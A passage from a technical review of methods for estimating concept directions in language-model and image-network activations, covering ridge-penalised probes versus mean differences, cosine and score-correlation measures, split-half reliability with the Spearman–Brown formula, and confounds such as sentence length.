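so doubling the number of examples halves the best penalty. With 200 examples, cross-validation may choose a strong penalty and return something close to the mean difference. With 200,000 examples of the same concept in the same network, it will choose a weak one and return something close to the filter. Two teams could report quite different directions for honesty, say, only because one of them had more data.

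Validation accuracy can also be too imprecise to distinguish between values of λ. With 100 validation examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is about the difference in accuracy between λ = 1 and λ = 3 for the reviews. Those two penalties give directions 10 degrees apart. In thousands of dimensions, values of λ that tie on validation accuracy could give directions much further apart, and the fitted direction would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

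One common safeguard is to take the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. This favours steadier directions, but it still selects λ by predictive score. Choosing λ for stability alone doesn't work either, because the mean difference would usually be the most stable fitted direction, and a fixed vector that didn't depend on the data would always be more stable still. Someone who wants the pattern can compute c without choosing λ.

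### RAPTOR

RAPTOR, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, is logistic regression on standardised embeddings with a carefully tuned ridge penalty. For every model, layer and concept, it works as follows:

1. Fit the probe at 100 values of λ, from 10⁴/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples.
2. Keep the value with the highest validation accuracy. In a tie, the strongest penalty wins.
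3. Refit on the training and validation data together, reducing λ in proportion to the larger sample so that the total penalty stays the same.
4. Convert the weights to the original space and scale them to length 1.

Gao and colleagues also ran the same probe with λ fixed at 1/n, the default in the scikit-learn library. At the best layer, the fixed probe averaged 83.6%, compared with 82.7% for the mean difference and 86.6% for the tuned probe. So about three quarters of the tuned probe's advantage over the mean difference came from tuning λ, and the rest came from using logistic regression.

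This is clearest on CommonClaim, a dataset of general-knowledge claims. The mean difference beat the fixed probe by 0.3 to 4.1 points across all six models, and the tuned probe beat the mean difference by 3 to 4 points in every model. An intermediate penalty can therefore give better predictions from limited data than either a weak penalty or the mean difference. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because the mean-difference classifier also used a simple threshold and unstandardised embeddings.

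Tuning also made the directions more stable. In 18 combinations of model and dataset, Gao and colleagues refitted each method 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. Averaged over layers, the median similarity was 0.90 for the tuned probe, 0.81 for the fixed probe and 0.99 for the mean difference. The tuned probe had a higher similarity than the fixed one in 15 of the 18 cases, even though its λ could change from run to run. Tuning probably mostly chose penalties stronger than 1/n.

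These figures are less impressive than they look because any two runs shared about 80% of their examples. With that much overlap, even the mean difference between two randomly labelled groups would score about 0.8. Split-half agreement, which compares directions from separate halves of the data, is a stricter test.

The paper includes a mathematical theory of how λ affects a logistic probe when the numbers of examples and dimensions are similar. The theory splits the fitted vector into a part along the true direction and a perpendicular part, which is noise, and calculates how λ changes their balance. This explains why accuracy can rise and then fall as the penalty grows. But the theory assumes that embeddings vary equally in every direction, in which case the pattern and the filter point the same way. It therefore covers how a penalty suppresses noise but not how a penalty turns a probe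 away from the filter, which happens even with unlimited data.

Gao and colleagues intend these directions for steering, but their experiments don't show that tuning λ helps with it. They had a language model rate how strongly movie reviews written with and without steering expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings were 2.9 for RAPTOR, 2.1 for a competing method that estimates a whole distribution of directions, and 1.7 without steering. This comparison didn't include the fixed probe or the mean difference.

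### Is an unpenalised direction better for steering?

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) argue for leaving out the regularisation penalty. They trained a network to compress text descriptions of molecules into 256 numbers and then reconstruct the text. They fitted linear regressions from these embeddings to computed chemical properties, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. To steer, they moved an embedding along the fitted weights and decoded the result into a new molecule.

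Ridge regression predicted the properties of new molecules better than ordinary least squares, with an average R² over 14 properties of 0.741 compared with 0.707. After the researchers removed what simple text features, such as length, could predict, the averages were 0.625 and 0.564. They still used ordinary least squares for steering, because a penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector and so distort its geometry.

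Shrinking is harmless here because Elabid and colleagues scale every direction to length 1 before using it. Regularisation does rotate the direction, but calling this a distortion assumes that the least-squares direction is undistorted. The least-squares direction is the filter, which already points away from the pattern (the direction in which embeddings move when the property changes) wherever the embeddings have correlated or unequal variation. A ridge penalty turns it back towards the pattern. For the reviews, raising the first coordinate by 1 lowers the unrelated second coordinate by 0.8 along the least-squares direction, but by only 0.2 along the ridge direction with λ = 3. Concern for geometry is therefore a reason to use a penalty or, better still, the covariance direction itself.

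In this study, the penalty should have had little effect. The training set had 635,522 molecules and the strongest penalty the researchers list is α = 1,000, so λ was at most about 0.0016. Because the coordinates were standardised to variance 1, a component of average variance would lose less than 0.2% of its weight. Only components with almost no variance could change much.

Given the same numbers, the reported gain in R² is doubtful. With about 2,500 molecules per dimension, least squares overfits so little that no penalty could raise R² on new molecules by even 0.001. The reported gain averages 0.034 and reaches 0.073 for the number of rotatable bonds. If both regressions used the data and settings the study describes, something other than the penalty must differ between the two sets of results.

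Elabid and colleagues decoded molecules only along least-squares directions, so their steering experiments can't show whether a ridge direction would do worse. For six properties, the median over 50 starting molecules rose steadily along the least-squares directions, which shows that an unpenalised direction can steer this network. These directions were also very stable, with a median cosine close to 1 for nearly every property when the researchers refitted them on 100 resampled datasets. With that much data, leaving out the penalty does little harm. But if a probe is trained on a few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions without a penalty, its direction depends largely on noise and on which of the many exact fits the software returns.

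## How similar are two directions, and would a new sample give the same one?

Two teams that estimate an honesty direction from different texts will get different vectors, even if they use the same method on the same network. To judge whether the difference matters, we need a measure of similarity and an estimate of how much two directions would differ from sampling alone. Cosine similarity is the usual measure, but it can be low for two directions that score inputs almost identically and high for two that rank inputs in opposite orders.

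### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random unit vector in p dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√p, which is 0.058 in 300 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. If we rotate the space so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's p coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/p, and the standard deviation is the square root of that average.

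By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six standard deviations from zero, but the angle between the two directions is still 84 degrees. Directions can therefore be more similar than chance would predict and still have very little in common.

The figure 1/√p can also understate chance, because the errors in estimated directions are largest where the embeddings vary most. For two unrelated noise vectors with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√p_eff, where

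p_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This effective number of dimensions equals p when all variances are equal. Suppose instead that ten of 4,096 dimensions carry half the total variance and the rest share the other half equally. Then p_eff is about 40, and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.16. Researchers can measure the chance level for their own data by shuffling the labels and estimating the direction again.

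### Score correlation

The score correlation is the correlation between the projection scores that two directions give to the same inputs:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

If the embeddings vary equally in every direction, this equals the cosine. Otherwise, it gives more weight to components along which the embeddings vary more.

In the product-review example, the two coordinate axes are perpendicular, but the scores along them correlate at 0.57 because longer reviews have higher values on both. Two directions can also have a high cosine and negatively correlated scores. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 0.01 on the first and 100 on the second. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 because both point mainly along the first coordinate. But inputs hardly differ on that coordinate, so differences in score come mainly from the second, which the two directions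 weight with opposite signs, and the score correlation is −0.98.

Score correlation is the better measure if the only goal is to score inputs. The vector itself matters for describing or steering a network, including components along which ordinary inputs hardly vary, because steering moves an activation along all of them.

The score correlation also depends on which inputs we use. Two directions that both separate positive reviews from negative ones will have correlated scores over a mixed set, because both scores vary with the label. The pattern and the filter have a score correlation of 0.82 over all reviews but only 0.60 within each group. The within-group figure is more relevant to whether the two directions rank positive reviews in the same order.

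### Comparing directions in the same units

Before comparing a probe trained on standardised embeddings with a mean difference, we need to convert its weights to the original space, as Gao and colleagues do. But the conversion doesn't settle which units to compare in. If we divide the second coordinate of every review by 10, the cosine between the pattern and the filter is 0.12. If we then standardise both coordinates, it is 0.87. The score correlation is 0.82 in both cases, because a change of coordinates alters the weights and Σ in ways that cancel. (This applies to any two fixed ways of scoring. A mean difference recomputed in new units usually scores inputs differently, but this one doesn't because its second entry is zero.)

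Yao and colleagues show that only rotations and uniform scaling are sure to preserve cosines, and that cosines between directions are arbitrary at some places in a language model. An attention layer weights earlier tokens using dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. We can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix, and the keys by its inverse transpose, without changing the dot products or the model's output. The cosine between two directions in query space therefore depends on which of many equivalent versions of the model we use. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, and this particular change doesn't affect it.

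### An inner product based on the vocabulary

Park and colleagues try to find the right units by proposing an inner product for a model's output vectors. They assume that if two concepts can vary independently, the scores of a randomly drawn vocabulary word for those concepts should be uncorrelated. For example, learning that the word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

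Write γ for the output vector of a random word, and suppose the inner product of two vectors u and v is uᵀMv for some matrix M. Let the columns of G be the vectors for p independently variable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under this inner product. If they are perpendicular, GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The assumption about random words adds that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is a diagonal matrix D. Its entries remain unknown. Park and colleagues set D = I, which amounts to giving every concept's scores the same variance across the vocabulary, and obtain

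⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies this inner product to directions for different languages. It gives an equivalent method, which is to whiten the output vectors by multiplying each one by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary dot product.

If γ_W and γ_Z are the directions of concepts W and Z among the output vectors, the vectors that change those concepts are Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z. We can score every word in the vocabulary by the dot product of its output vector with each of these. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly the whitened cosine between γ_W and γ_Z, so a cosine of zero means that the two concepts' scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

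Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Under their whitened inner product, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as those for different verb endings, formed blocks of higher similarity. The ordinary cosine gave roughly similar results, except that the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the whitened inner product still showed meaningful structure, but the ordinary cosine did not.

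*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that we should expect directions to be nearly perpendicular anyway. It mainly criticizes the follow-up work on categories and hierarchies, which uses the same whitening. Whitening pushes all the output vectors towards being perpendicular, and could make them exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as words. The paper reports similar geometry for made-up categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and for untrained, random output vectors. Words for joy scored around zero on the sadness direction, although one might expect negative scores.

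The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The blocks of related concepts are better evidence, but shared words could produce part of them. For example, "accept" is paired with "accepts" for one concept and with "accepted" for another. If the vectors for these three words were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5.

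### The sampling error of a mean difference

Suppose we estimate the true mean difference Δ from n examples per group, and the embeddings in each group vary around their mean with variance σ² in every direction. Each group's average then has variance σ²/n in each coordinate, and subtracting one independent average from the other doubles this to 2σ²/n. (Schnoor and colleagues give the general covariance matrix, Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋.) The estimate is therefore Δ plus an error whose squared length, over all p coordinates, is about 2pσ²/n.

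For two estimates from separate samples, the errors are unrelated, so the dot product averages ‖Δ‖². The squared length of each estimate averages ‖Δ‖² + 2pσ²/n because its own error adds to it. The cosine between them is then approximately

r = ‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2pσ²/n).

The cosine between one estimate and the true direction is about √r, which is higher because only one of the two vectors contains errors. The table shows the results for p = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖Δ‖ = 10, with normally distributed groups of equal size and a threshold halfway between their true means:

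| Examples per group | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with true direction | Correctly classified | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 95.0% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 99.9% | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.93 | over 99.99% | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

With 50 examples per group, each estimate is 52 degrees from the true direction but classifies almost perfectly. The gap between the group means is 10 along the true direction and 6.2 along the estimated one. The standard deviation within each group is 1 along both, because these embeddings vary equally in every direction, so the groups still barely overlap along the estimate. High accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't show that we have estimated the direction accurately enough to describe it or steer with it.

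Split-half agreement estimates r from a single dataset, but each half has only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores, converts it into the agreement we would expect between two full-sized samples:

r_full = 2r / (1 + r).

Substituting the expression for r confirms this, because doubling n halves the error term. If the directions from two halves with 50 examples per group have a cosine of 0.38, the directions from two samples of 100 per group should have a cosine of 0.55, and the direction from all the data should have a cosine of about 0.74 with the true one.

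We can also estimate how much data we need. Raising the agreement from r to a target t takes

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − r) / r]

times as many examples. Going from 0.38 to 0.9 takes nearly 15 times as many, or about 740 per group.

These formulas assume the examples are independent. Matched pairs, such as two messages about the same topic, can reduce the error because features common to both messages cancel. For pairs, we replace 2pσ² with the trace of the covariance matrix of the pair differences. Several pairs about one topic tend to share errors, so they contain less information than the same number of pairs about different topics.

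### When a few dimensions carry most of the variance

If the variances are unequal, we replace pσ² with tr W, the total variance within groups, and the expected cosine is roughly

‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2 tr(W)/n).

Suppose the total variance is still 4,096, but ten dimensions account for half of it and the concept affects only the other dimensions. With 50 examples per group, the expected cosine is still about 0.38. But the standard deviation of the cosine across pairs of samples is now about 0.1, up from 0.01, so the agreement from a single split can be misleading.

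Accuracy also falls, from 99.9% to about two thirds, although the true direction would still classify almost perfectly. About a third of the estimate's squared length now lies along the ten noisy dimensions. New inputs also vary widely along these dimensions, so most of the variation in their scores is noise. A regression with a moderate penalty should do better here than the mean difference because it would put little weight on those dimensions.

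Score correlation within groups can be misleading when two estimates have large errors along the same few dimensions. Their scores can then be similar because both mostly measure those dimensions. To rule this out, we can also check how well the scores predict the labels of new examples.

### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* tests how repeatable a sentiment direction is. Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, four on each of 25 topics, with one message in each pair expressing pleasure and the other annoyance. The researchers ran the messages through three sizes of Gemma 4 and through AfroLlama, and took the activations either at the final token or averaged over all tokens.

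They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. For each of 100 random splits of the fifteen into groups of seven and eight, they computed a mean difference from each group and took the cosine between the two. They kept all the pairs about a topic in the same group. If both groups contained messages about a delayed bus, for example, features specific to that topic could enter both directions and inflate the agreement.

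At the final token, agreement was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba in all four models. The table also gives the accuracy of logistic regression probes trained on the ten selection topics and tested on the other fifteen, at the same layers:

| Language | Tokens per word | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
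| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

The weakest case was Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, with an agreement of 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30. The probe was still right 62.5% of the time, with an interval that excluded 50%. Across both ways of reading activations, accuracy was above chance in all 23 combinations that had a suitable layer. But accuracy and agreement both fell from English to Yoruba, so the Yoruba results show a weak signal that is hard to estimate, unlike the calculated example, where accuracy was nearly perfect.

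According to the formula for the amount of data, the 4B-class Gemma model would need about 10 topics per half in English to reach an agreement of 0.9, while the smallest model would need about 600 in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is very uncertain because the interval for the current agreement includes zero.

#### Mean differences and probe weights

The researchers also trained a logistic regression probe on each half, converted its weights to the original space, and measured how well the two halves' weights agreed over twenty splits. Mean differences agreed better than probe weights in all 23 combinations, and the 95% interval for the gap in agreement excluded zero in 17 of them. For English in the 4B-class Gemma model, final-token agreement was 0.88 for mean differences and 0.68 for probe weights. For Hausa in the 12B model, the values were 0.61 and 0.15.

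The 23 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same texts and models. The researchers had also chosen each layer to maximise the agreement between mean differences, and they gave every probe the same penalty. A stronger penalty might have made the probes more stable, as tuning did for Gao and colleagues. The comparison uses only cosines, but probe weights can differ mainly along directions in which activations hardly vary, so the probes' scores might be much more similar than their weights.

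#### The sentence-length check

A direction can be highly repeatable and still represent something other than sentiment, such as sentence length. To find a length direction, the researchers averaged the two activations in each pair, which should largely cancel sentiment, and contrasted the averages for pairs above and below the median word count. They rejected any layer where the length and sentiment directions had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more.

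Without the check, they would have chosen layer 2 for Yoruba in AfroLlama with averaged tokens, where agreement between the sentiment directions was 0.94. The sentiment direction there had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with length. This may be because the average included special tokens, such as a marker that opens the text. If the activation at such a marker is far larger than the others, the average depends mostly on length, because that activation is divided by the number of tokens.

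The results depend on the threshold. No layer passed at 0.15 in this case, but one did at 0.20, with an agreement of 0.39. Across thresholds from 0.10 to 0.25, 16 of the 24 combinations of model, language and reading method kept the same layer. In layers where a few dimensions dominate, the similarity between two unrelated directions can exceed 0.15 by chance, so the check may also reject layers for reasons unrelated to length.

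#### Allowing for noise when comparing texts

The researchers compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from translations of the English messages. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Sampling noise in both estimated directions would lower the cosine even if the true directions were identical.

If two samples A and B have the same true direction and independent errors, the expected cosine between their estimates is

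h = √(r_full,A · r_full,B),

with each r_full computed from split-half agreement by the Spearman–Brown formula. For Hausa in the 4B-class Gemma model, the final-token cosine between native texts and human translations was 0.43, compared with an h of 0.74. The interval for this gap runs from −0.18 to 0.79, so we can't tell whether the true directions differ. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, the cosine with machine translations was 0.16, with an h of 0.57 and an interval for the gap from 0.22 to 0.61. Noise alone is an unlikely explanation there. Dividing the observed cosine by h gives a rough estimate of 0.28 for the cosine between the true directions.

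When the researchers translated native messages into English and back, all fifteen cosines with the originals exceeded h. The formula doesn't apply to this comparison because the retranslated messages come from the same native sentences, so the two sets of directions have similar errors.

#### What limits the comparison

Tokens per word rose as agreement fell, but three languages are too few to show that one causes the other. The languages also differ in grammar and in how much training text the models had for each. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each on different topics, so a split by topic can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of writer. The study covers only sentiment.

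### When the negative examples are random

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a common setting in image networks, where researchers have a fixed set of images showing a concept and draw N random images as the negative group. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of a direction's coordinates over repeated draws. For the mean difference, only the average of the random images changes between draws, so this sum is tr(Σ_z)/N and halves when N doubles. Here Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the random examples.

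Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N for penalised logistic regression if the fitted weights settle on a limit and the random examples surround the average concept example. They derive similar results for support vector machines. In experiments with N between 10 and 300, the variance fell at roughly this rate in models of images, text, census data, and images combined with text. The choice of layer, penalty and software settings mainly changed the variance at a given N. In their comparison on census data, the mean difference had the lowest variance for a given computing time.

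This variance reflects only the choice of random examples. Suppose we have 50 concept examples and 300 random ones, with p = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖Δ‖ = 10 as before. If we draw new random examples but keep the same concept examples, the two directions will have a cosine of about 0.93, because they share the error in the concept average. If we also draw new concept examples, the cosine will be about 0.51. Unlimited random examples would raise that 0.51 only to 0.55. Collecting more concept examples would help more, though it usually takes more work.

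Adding more examples doesn't fix a badly chosen negative group either. Schnoor and colleagues note that a concept vector can depend strongly on the choice of negative examples, which is rather arbitrary. As a worst case, they constructed vectors for an image network that pushed a concept's measured influence on chosen classes towards positive or negative, as they wished.

#### A score that doesn't settle

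A more stable direction doesn't always give more stable conclusions. TCAV first measures how sensitive each zebra image's "zebra" score is to the stripes direction. The variance of this sensitivity falls as 1/N. The final TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. In most of the settings that Wenkmann and Garreau tested, the variance of this final score stayed roughly constant as N grew, or fell at first and then levelled off.

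They attribute this to images with sensitivities at or near zero, where a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign. If 20% of the images flip together and are positive half the time, the TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.1, however small the changes in the direction are. If an image's sensitivity is exactly zero in the limit, its sign keeps flipping however large N gets. If the sensitivity is only close to zero in the limit, the sign eventually settles, so some of the observed plateaus might end at a larger N than they tried.

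Their recommendations therefore depend on the goal. For a stable direction, they suggest using the mean difference with as many random examples as possible in a single run. For a stable TCAV score, they suggest dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Reporting the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive sensitivities would also avoid the problem with signs, although a few images with very large sensitivities could then dominate the average.

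### A procedure for measuring reliability

The following procedure adapts the three-language study's method to most kinds of text or image data:

1. Group examples that share a topic, author, template or source, and never divide a group between halves. If two of these overlap, as topic and author did in that study, use the larger groups.
2. Set some groups aside to choose the layer, token position and penalty. Measure agreement only on the remaining groups.
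3. Split the remaining groups in half at random and fit a direction to each half. Do everything separately in each half, including any standardisation, and convert the weights to the original space before taking the cosine. Repeat this about 100 times, average the cosines, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula.
4. Find the chance level by swapping the positive and negative labels for a random half of the groups and repeating step 3. Do this many times, always swapping all the pairs in a group together.
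5. If the direction is for scoring, also compute the correlation between the two halves' scores on examples from neither half, both overall and within each label.
6. Compute an interval by leaving out one group at a time.

For the last step, let m be the number of groups, T₋ⱼ the agreement without group j, and T̄ the average of these values. The jackknife standard error is

√[((m − 1)/m) Σⱼ (T₋ⱼ − T̄)²].

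With 15 groups, a 95% interval extends about 2.14 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The spread over the 100 random splits can't replace this calculation, because all the splits reuse the same examples. The researchers who ran the three-language study tested intervals of this kind in simulations, and the intervals contained the true value between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time. The researchers didn't test the method on probe weights.

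The interval is calculated with the chosen layer held fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing that layer. Repeating the whole procedure with different groups set aside gives a rough idea of the size of that uncertainty. The researchers did this twenty times for final-token Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, and 18 of the divisions had a layer that passed the length check. Across those 18, the procedure selected 12 different layers, and agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

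## Does the direction track the named concept or something correlated with it?

A direction can be stable across samples without representing the concept it is named after. For example, the Yoruba sentiment direction almost coincided with a direction for sentence length. The usual cause is a confound, another property that differs between the groups and so affects the direction.

### How a confound enters the direction

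In the earlier formula for true and false statements, x = ya + t, we can split t into a part due to length and a remainder:

x = ya + zg + e,

where y is the truth label, a is the displacement due to truth, z is the length, g is the displacement when length rises by one unit, and e is the remainder. If true statements are longer by δ on average, and e has the same average in both groups, then

Δ = a + δg.

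The mean difference gains the length direction multiplied by the gap in length. It makes no difference how much length varies within each group.

For a regression, that variation matters a great deal. Let s² be the variance of length within groups and E the covariance matrix of e, and suppose that e is unrelated to length. Then W = E + s²ggᵀ, and for each extra unit of length, the score along the filter w = W⁻¹Δ changes by

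w·g = (gᵀE⁻¹a + δ gᵀE⁻¹g) / (1 + s² gᵀE⁻¹g).

As s² grows, this approaches zero, so the regression cancels a confound that varies widely within the groups. If s² is zero, length and truth can't be distinguished from the data, and the regression puts most weight on whichever is represented with less noise.

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, plus noise with variance 1. The second coordinate is the length plus noise with variance 0.25. True statements are longer by 2 units on average, so Δ = (2, 2). In a "fixed" dataset, all statements in a group have the same length. In a "varied" dataset, length has a variance of 3.75 within each group. The table shows how well each direction classifies new statements when the length gap is the same as in training, absent, or reversed:

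| Dataset | Direction | Angle from truth | Same gap | No gap | Reversed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Mean difference (1, 1) | 45° | 81.4% | 67.3% | 50% |
| Varied | Filter (4, 1) | 14° | 86.8% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Fixed | Mean difference (1, 1) | 45° | 96.3% | 81.4% | 50% |
| Fixed | Filter (1, 4) | 76° | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

These figures assume equal-sized, normally distributed groups and a threshold halfway between the training means. The pure truth direction, (1, 0), would score 84.1% in every column. The filter always scores higher when the length gap stays the same. When the gap changes, the filter is the better choice if lengths varied in training and a much worse choice if they didn't.

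### Which method copes better with spurious correlations?

Some researchers prefer the mean difference because they expect regression to exploit spurious correlations, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma built representations that contained the feature for a network's main task but not the concept they probed for. When the feature and the concept were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose with the correlation, although the concept was still absent.

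*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tests logistic regression on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each with a truthful answer and a common misconception. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.731, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). The paper attributes this result to style, because the truthful answers are longer and more hedged.

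Neither result favours the mean difference, which would also pick up a gap in length or hedging. The weakness of logistic regression that Marks and Tegmark illustrate doesn't favour it either, because that weakness involves variation unrelated to truth, like length in the product-review example, rather than features that differ between the groups.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) compared logistic regression with the mean difference, training both on simple true and false statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of elements. On topics left out of training, logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time and the mean difference 92.2%. The paper also tested both methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies in role-play scenarios, including one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly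 truthful replies, the mean difference was right 90.5% of the time and logistic regression 79%.

The role-play result is the best evidence for the mean difference, but it comes from one model and 104 replies. Bürger and colleagues didn't identify what the regression relied on, so a spurious correlation is only one possible explanation. The regression's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across training samples, compared with 1.5 for the mean difference, which suggests estimation error contributed.

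*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds logistic regression and support vector machines more accurate than the mean difference on held-out statements, but these come from the same datasets as the training statements. The comparison therefore can't reveal a confound that both sets share.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same every time the word appeared, then trained the probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

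Low selectivity can be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, in which "love" would always be a noun or always a verb and the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted a language model scored 74.5% on random tags and 94.3% on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

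With a fitted direction, researchers more often shuffle the labels among the examples, as Erk and Apidianaki did with their ratings. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used 45 pairs of true and false statements to find a direction with an AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Randomly swapping "true" and "false" within pairs and repeating the whole procedure gave an average of 0.588. The 0.088 above chance shows how much picking the best of many layers can raise the score by itself.

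Another control replaces the network instead of the labels. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

These controls rule out memorisation and lucky choices, but they can't detect a confound. A direction that measures only length would easily beat a shuffled-label baseline if length predicts the real labels. To test for a known confound such as length, we can shuffle labels only among examples of the same length.

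*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether position explains the success of probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it answer correctly when copied into a run without the reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position. The controls therefore used labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

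Random directions provide a different baseline. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues proposed finding a truth direction without labels by requiring that "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get opposite verdicts. A researcher who retested the method found that untrained random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The trained directions did better, but on those datasets their accuracy should be compared with 75% rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

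Part of the explanation is that the method leaves the sign of the direction open. If we choose the sign that gives the higher accuracy, no direction scores below 50%. When the within-group variance is spread over many dimensions, a random direction has an expected accuracy of about

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(‖Δ‖ / (2√tr W)).

For the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and ‖Δ‖ = 10, this is 52.5%. It reaches 75% when ‖Δ‖² = 4 tr W. If the groups are equal in size, the difference between them then accounts for half of the total variance. In such a dataset, high accuracy is weak evidence for any particular direction.

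### Balancing the data or regressing out the confound

If the groups have the same average length, δ is zero and length does not contribute to the mean difference. When the averages can't be matched, including both long and short statements in each group still helps a regression separate the effect of length from that of the concept.

The statements used to fit a direction also need to be balanced across topics. After removing the two main truth directions they had found, Bürger and colleagues could still find a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work for other topics. They concluded that some features correlate with truth only within a topic, so they used equal numbers of statements from each topic to keep any one topic's features from dominating.

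Ending sentences with a full stop can change what the direction tracks. Vicidomini's pairs differ only in the last word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without a full stop, that word is the last token, so the direction partly separates words instead of judgements. At the input layer, before the network has computed anything, AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models without the full stop and was exactly 0.5 with it, because the last tokens were then identical.

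If we have measured a confound, we can also regress it out. We predict y from z with a linear regression and keep the residual y_res, the part of y that length doesn't predict. Because y_res is uncorrelated with z,

Cov(x, y_res) = a Var(y_res),

provided that e is uncorrelated with both y and z. In the varied dataset, this recovers the truth direction exactly. In the fixed dataset, length predicts every label, so there is nothing left to fit. The least-squares weights for y_res are proportional to (5, −1) in the varied dataset, so they subtract length instead of ignoring it.

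Elabid and colleagues used residuals to check whether their molecular directions tracked chemistry or only features of the text descriptions, such as length. R² fell from 0.895 to 0.831 for the share of carbon atoms that form only single bonds, and from 0.975 to 0.655 for the number of non-hydrogen atoms.

The larger drop is less serious than it looks. Atom count has a rank correlation of 0.976 with description length, so the text features may well predict 95% of the variance in atom count. Explaining 65.5% of the remaining 5% would leave 1.7% of the original variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Having more atoms makes the description longer, so regressing out length removes some of the variation in atom count itself. This kind of correction also can't account for unmeasured confounds.

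### Truth and association

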